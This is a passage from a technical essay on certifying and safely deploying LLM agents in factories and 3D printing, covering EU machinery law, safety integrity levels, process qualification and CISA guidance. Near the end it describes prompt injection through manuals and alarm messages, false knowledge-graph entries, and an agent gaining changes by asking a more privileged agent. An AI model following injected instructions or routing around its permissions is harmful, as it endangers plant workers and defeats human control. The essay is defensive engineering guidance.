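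The European Union now defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Omnibus excludes systems that only assist users, optimise performance or automate work. The agent that suggests settings falls under this exclusion, even though the machine it works with could burn someone.

A component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. If the printer's agent can set any temperature and nothing else limits the heater, a mistake could cause a fire. The agent would then meet the definition, even if the vendor called it an assistant. With an independent cut-off that the agent can't change, the same mistake would usually only ruin a part. A limit written only in the agent's prompt, like the 205°C limit in LLM-3D Print, wouldn't give the same protection.

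The settings agent might therefore become a safety component without needing assessment by a notified body, because the Machinery Regulation requires that assessment only for systems that ensure safety functions. Its manufacturer would still have to prevent the fire. The simplest way is to install the cut-off, which also keeps the agent out of the more difficult category.

### How standards set a failure rate

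Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system acting correctly, for example by cutting the power when a guard opens. IEC 61508 is the general standard, IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related controls of machines. Engineers start with the hazard and work out how reliable the protection must be.

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling about once in ten years, and the company can tolerate a dangerous overpressure no more than once in 5,000 years. If nothing else prevents the overpressure, the highest acceptable probability *p* that the shutdown system fails when needed is

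*p* = (1/5,000) / (1/10) = 0.002

or one failure in 500 demands. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this one falls in SIL 2.

| Level | Probability of failure when rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
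| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Under ISO 13849, engineers determine a required performance level, from a to e, based on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. Level d covers the same range of failures per hour as SIL 2.

### Why a language model is hard to certify

These rates mainly describe hardware, which breaks at random. Software fails because someone specified or wrote it wrongly, so the standards also require developers to write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code, and review and test the result. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "always close the valve above 1.3 bar" to particular weights in a language model.

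Testing alone would take too long. If a system has passed *n* independent, representative trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below *p* when

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*

Showing that the reactor meets its target of 0.002 would take about 1,500 trials without a failure. Showing that a robot's safety function in continuous use has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours would take three million hours without one, or about 340 years on one machine. In tests by Vyas and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini handled a stuck cooling valve in all ten runs. By the same calculation, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

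It is also hard to define representative trials for an agent, because its input can include any alarm text, operator message or retrieved document. Earlier trials might no longer apply after a change to a new model version or a longer prompt. Fixing the version and making the output repeatable would help, but the model could then repeat the same wrong answer every time. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

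Designers therefore usually keep the language model outside the safety function. An interlock or separate shutdown system provides the protection, and engineers certify it by established methods. A small machine-learning model with one narrow task, such as detecting people, may be easier to certify than a language model because its developers can describe its inputs and errors more completely.

### An agent outside the safety function still affects it

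An agent that only changes setpoints can increase the reliability required of the shutdown system, even if the two aren't connected. If the agent runs the reactor so close to its limits that cooling problems occur once in five years instead of once in ten, the shutdown system's acceptable failure probability halves, from 0.002 to 0.001.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives guidance on functional safety and AI but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI that takes part in a safety function from AI that is outside the function but can affect how often it has to act. It also sorts AI into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide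 requirements and worked examples.

An agent can also reduce the burden on a safety system, as several did in the simulated acetone plant. Weakening the interlocks in return would be a mistake. Under IEC 61511, engineers can credit an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten, unless they build it to the standard's safety requirements. They can't take even that credit if an error in the same system may have caused the problem.

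### Approval of a fixed printing process

Some industries qualify the production process to establish that a printed part is strong enough, which safety certification doesn't do. NASA's 2021 standard for printed spaceflight hardware, NASA-STD-6030, is a strict example.

The producer first qualifies a combination of machine, material, settings and later treatments by testing material made with it. Further test pieces provide the strength values that designers may use. The producer then writes a production plan for the part, makes a trial part, and examines it, partly by cutting it up. Once reviewers approve the evidence, the producer locks the process and must use it for later parts. Test pieces from production builds help show whether the process has drifted.

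Suppose the approved laser power is 200 watts, and an agent raises it to 210 at layer 400 because a camera image suggests poor melting. The change may improve the part, but the strength values came from material printed at 200 watts, so the producer would have to treat the change as a departure from the approved process. Engineers would then decide whether to scrap the part or look for enough evidence to accept it.

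That evidence may be hard to get. A scan can find pores but can't measure how many load cycles the metal will survive. Test pieces from the same build help only if they received the same change at the same height. If the agent raised the power only where it was printing the part, the test pieces beside it would still represent the old process.

Fixed settings don't always produce the same part, as Pak and colleagues found with glass-filled nylon. A controller that corrected for an ageing laser or uneven heating might make parts more consistent.

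### Qualifying a range or a control method

A producer and its customer could agree to qualify a range instead of a single setting, such as a laser power of 190 to 210 watts and a speed of 950 to 1,050 mm/s. Each setting may vary by only 5%, but the laser energy per millimetre is power divided by speed, so it can vary from 0.181 to 0.221 joules, about 10% either side of the normal 0.200. The producer would therefore have to test combinations of the highest and lowest settings as well as each setting alone.

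Two settings have four combinations of highest and lowest values and three have eight, but the 13 settings in Samani and Atkeson's study would have 8,192, so a practical range can include only a few settings. Designers would also have to use the strength of the weakest acceptable combination, so a wider range could mean a heavier part. The tests should include changes made partway through a build, because the part may behave differently at the boundary between two settings than it does under either one. Ordinary code can then enforce the range.

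Qualifying a control method means approving the rule for changing a setting. For Oak Ridge's temperature-based speed controller, the customer could approve the thermal cameras, the calculation, the target temperature and the speed limits. The speed would then vary from layer to layer under the same approved method.

A language model is poorly suited to this approach because it doesn't follow a short, stable rule that someone could approve. It is more useful before qualification, when it can propose settings and help engineers find a range worth testing. During an approved build, a conventional controller could make the corrections while the agent watched for unusual defects and called an engineer. If an agent chose settings during production, whoever approved the process would have to assume that it might choose any value in the range, including the worst one.

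### Official advice on plant networks

The 2025 guidance by CISA and its partners advises against using language models for safety decisions. It also recommends that the plant send data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent access to the control network. For data going to business networks, it suggests one-way transfers and storage areas where people can audit what passes through.

A strictly one-way connection suits an agent that analyses faults or drafts a production plan, but an agent that changes setpoints needs a way to send commands back. A factory could have a gateway on the plant side collect the agent's proposed commands, check them against fixed limits and pass on only those that are permitted, so that the agent never logs in to a controller. This is a reasonable compromise, though it gives less separation than a one-way connection.

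Besides human approval, CISA's guidance recommends training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or a machine's vibration, and comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Such a comparison would have exposed the many false alarms in *LLM-ADAM*. Plants should log the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.

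Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also include AI failures in their safety procedures and plan how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators also need regular practice at running the plant without the agent. Buyers should ask vendors whether the AI features can be switched off and whether the equipment works without a constant internet connection.

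The agencies recommend testing an AI system on separate equipment before moving it into production, and acknowledge that most international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial plants. In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced further guidance on agents in general, warning of excessive access, unexpected behaviour and unclear accountability. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance concentrates on systems in which several agents each have their own tools, permissions and memory. In a factory, an agent with read-only access could get a machine changed by asking another agent that has more authority.

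### Manipulated text and false entries

Someone could place misleading instructions in the manuals, maintenance notes, alarm messages or supplier documents that an agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. The language model receives the retrieved text in the same prompt as its real instructions, so it may follow the misleading ones. Telling it to ignore suspicious text may help but can't guarantee safety.

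A false entry in a knowledge graph can last longer. Whether it comes from a deliberate change or an automatic extraction error, it can affect every later answer that uses it and any validator that relies on the same graph.

The best defence is to limit what a misled agent can do. An agent that reads outside documents should have as few write permissions as possible, and its commands should pass through code that retrieved text can't change. Engineers should keep safety limits in a separate, protected store. A person should approve new graph entries before they can affect a machine. Independent sensors and interlocks still protect the plant if a false entry gets through.

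European Union law covers part of this problem by requiring manufacturers to identify software and data that are critical to a machine's compliance and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. These requirements would probably apply to a knowledge graph that supplies a robot's permitted speeds, but not normally to one that contains marketing descriptions.

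In the *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), the machine-tool association CECIMO and other industry groups asked the Commission to postpone these cybersecurity requirements. They argued that the rules were unclear and that the relevant standards, expected in late 2026, would come too late. They wanted the same timetable as the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's wider law on the security of digital products, whose main requirements apply from December 2027. The complaint about standards is fair, but a factory can prevent an agent from changing its own limits before the standards are finished.
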